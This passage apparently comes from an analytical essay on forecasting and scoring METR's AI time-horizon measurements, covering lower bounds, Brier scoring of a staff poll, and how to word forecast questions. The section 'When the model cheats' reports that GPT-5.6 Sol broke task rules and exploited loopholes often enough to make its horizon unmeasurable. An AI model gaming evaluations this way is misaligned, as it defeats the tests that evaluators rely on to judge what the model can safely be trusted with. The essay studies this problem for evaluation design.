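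Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. Some of the evidence for the acceleration at Anthropic comes from internal models, so someone who counts only public models could reach a different conclusion about the trend.

For the strongest public models, METR may have only a lower bound on the time horizon. When it added Mythos Preview at a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that measurements above that level were unreliable. Forecasts can be scored against such a bound in the same way as against a censored task duration. A forecaster who gave a 76% probability to a horizon above 16 hours would get a logarithmic score of −ln 0.76, or 0.27, however they divided that 76% among longer horizons. But the bound can't settle a yes-or-no question about whether the horizon exceeds 32 hours.

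### When the model cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that it broke the rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had evaluated. Its 50% horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
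| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. The estimate that leaves out the cheating is too uncertain to use because it discards data from some of the most informative tasks.

An example shows how the range can become so wide. Suppose that on tasks of about 16 hours a model succeeds honestly 35% of the time, cheats 30% of the time, and fails the rest. Its success rate is 35% if METR counts cheating as failure, 50% if METR leaves it out, and 65% if METR counts it as success. With a slope of 0.4, those rates put the horizon at 5.5, 16 and 47 hours. The horizons are this far apart because the curve is shallow, so a moderate difference in success rate corresponds to a large difference in hours.

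How to score an attempt in which the model cheated depends on what the score is for. If the goal is to decide whether to delegate work to the model, cheating should count as a failure. If the goal is to measure what the model can do, counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because a model might exploit a loophole in a task it could have done properly. Leaving out these attempts could also skew the results, because models may be more likely to cheat when they are stuck.

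METR also has to decide what counts as cheating. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious attempts, and several reviewers then make the final decision. A forecaster is therefore partly predicting those reviewers' judgement.

### Scoring the METR staff poll

An informal poll of METR's staff gave 68% for a horizon above 16 hours and 29% for one above 32 hours. If these figures are read as probabilities, they can be scored with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). It is a proper score, and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

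If the answer to the 16-hour question is yes, the poll scores (0.68 − 1)² = 0.10, and if it is no, 0.68² = 0.46. For the 32-hour question, the scores are 0.50 for yes and 0.08 for no. Using the measurements of Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depends on the rule:

| Rule | Horizon that counts | Above 16 hours | Above 32 hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore values outside the suite's reliable range | 12 hours | No (0.46) | No (0.08) | 0.27 |
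| Accept the lower bound; cheating is failure | At least 16 hours | Yes (0.10) | No (0.08) | 0.09 |
| Leave out cheating | 71 hours | Yes (0.10) | Yes (0.50) | 0.30 |
| Cheating is success | Over 270 hours | Yes (0.10) | Yes (0.50) | 0.30 |

Depending on the rule used to resolve the questions, the same poll scores either very well or worse than answering 50% to everything. Even the good score requires counting "at least 16 hours" as "above 16 hours" and assuming that the true value is below 32 hours, which a lower bound of 16 doesn't show. The rule that ignores unreliable values is the worst choice here, because no reliable measurement on that suite could exceed 16 hours, so the answer would be no however good the models became.

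The staff's forecasts in the poll were also similar to Cotra's. If the staff's beliefs were log-normal, their two probabilities would imply a median of 22 hours, close to Cotra's 24. Fitting a log-normal distribution to her percentiles gives a 76% chance of a time horizon above 16 hours and a 31% chance of one above 32 hours. Cotra, who has since joined METR, has described starting from METR's trend, and her colleagues probably started from it too.

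Forecasters who extrapolate the same trend share its error, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose ten forecasts share an error of one doubling from the trend, and each also has an independent error of half a doubling. A single forecast will typically miss by 1.12 doublings and the average of all ten by 1.01, because averaging reduces only the independent errors. Converting Epoch's index into hours isn't an independent check either, because the conversion comes from METR's own horizons.

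### What to settle before anyone forecasts

A question about a future horizon should name the suite and the success rate, and say whether later corrections count. It should restrict the answer to public models or explain how to treat internal ones. It also needs separate dates for the model's release and METR's publication, a rule for cheating, and a rule for lower bounds. One version would be:

> What will be the highest 50% time horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 among models released to the public by 31 December 2026? The answer is based on the first value that METR publishes for each model by 31 March 2027, with cheating counted as failure. If METR gives only a lower bound, the forecast is scored as censored at that bound. If METR publishes no value for any model released after 30 June 2026, the question is cancelled.

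Scoring forecasts against the first published value prevents a later correction from reversing the result, but lets a known mistake decide it. The alternative is to use the values as they stand on a fixed date. Either rule works if forecasters know it in advance. Without the cancellation clause, a decision by METR to stop using the old suite would look like a halt in AI progress.

Questions about how fast time horizons grow would be less sensitive to METR's choices than questions about their length in hours, since doubling times barely changed in ErnestScribbler's re-analysis. A forecaster could therefore predict the ratio between two models' horizons on the same suite, which cancels any error that changes both by the same proportion. Errors that grow with task length would still affect the ratio, as would a change in how often models cheat.

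For models near the limit of the suite, it may be better to forecast without the fitted curve. Forecasters could build on Cotra's count of solved tasks and predict how many of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours the best model will solve in at least half of its attempts. That number wouldn't depend on the slope of a curve or on whether a task really takes people 20 hours or 40. But it can't go above 19, so forecasters would need harder tasks once models came close to solving them all. For tasks that take many weeks, METR's Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. Forecasting on that scale would first require a new set of human baselines.
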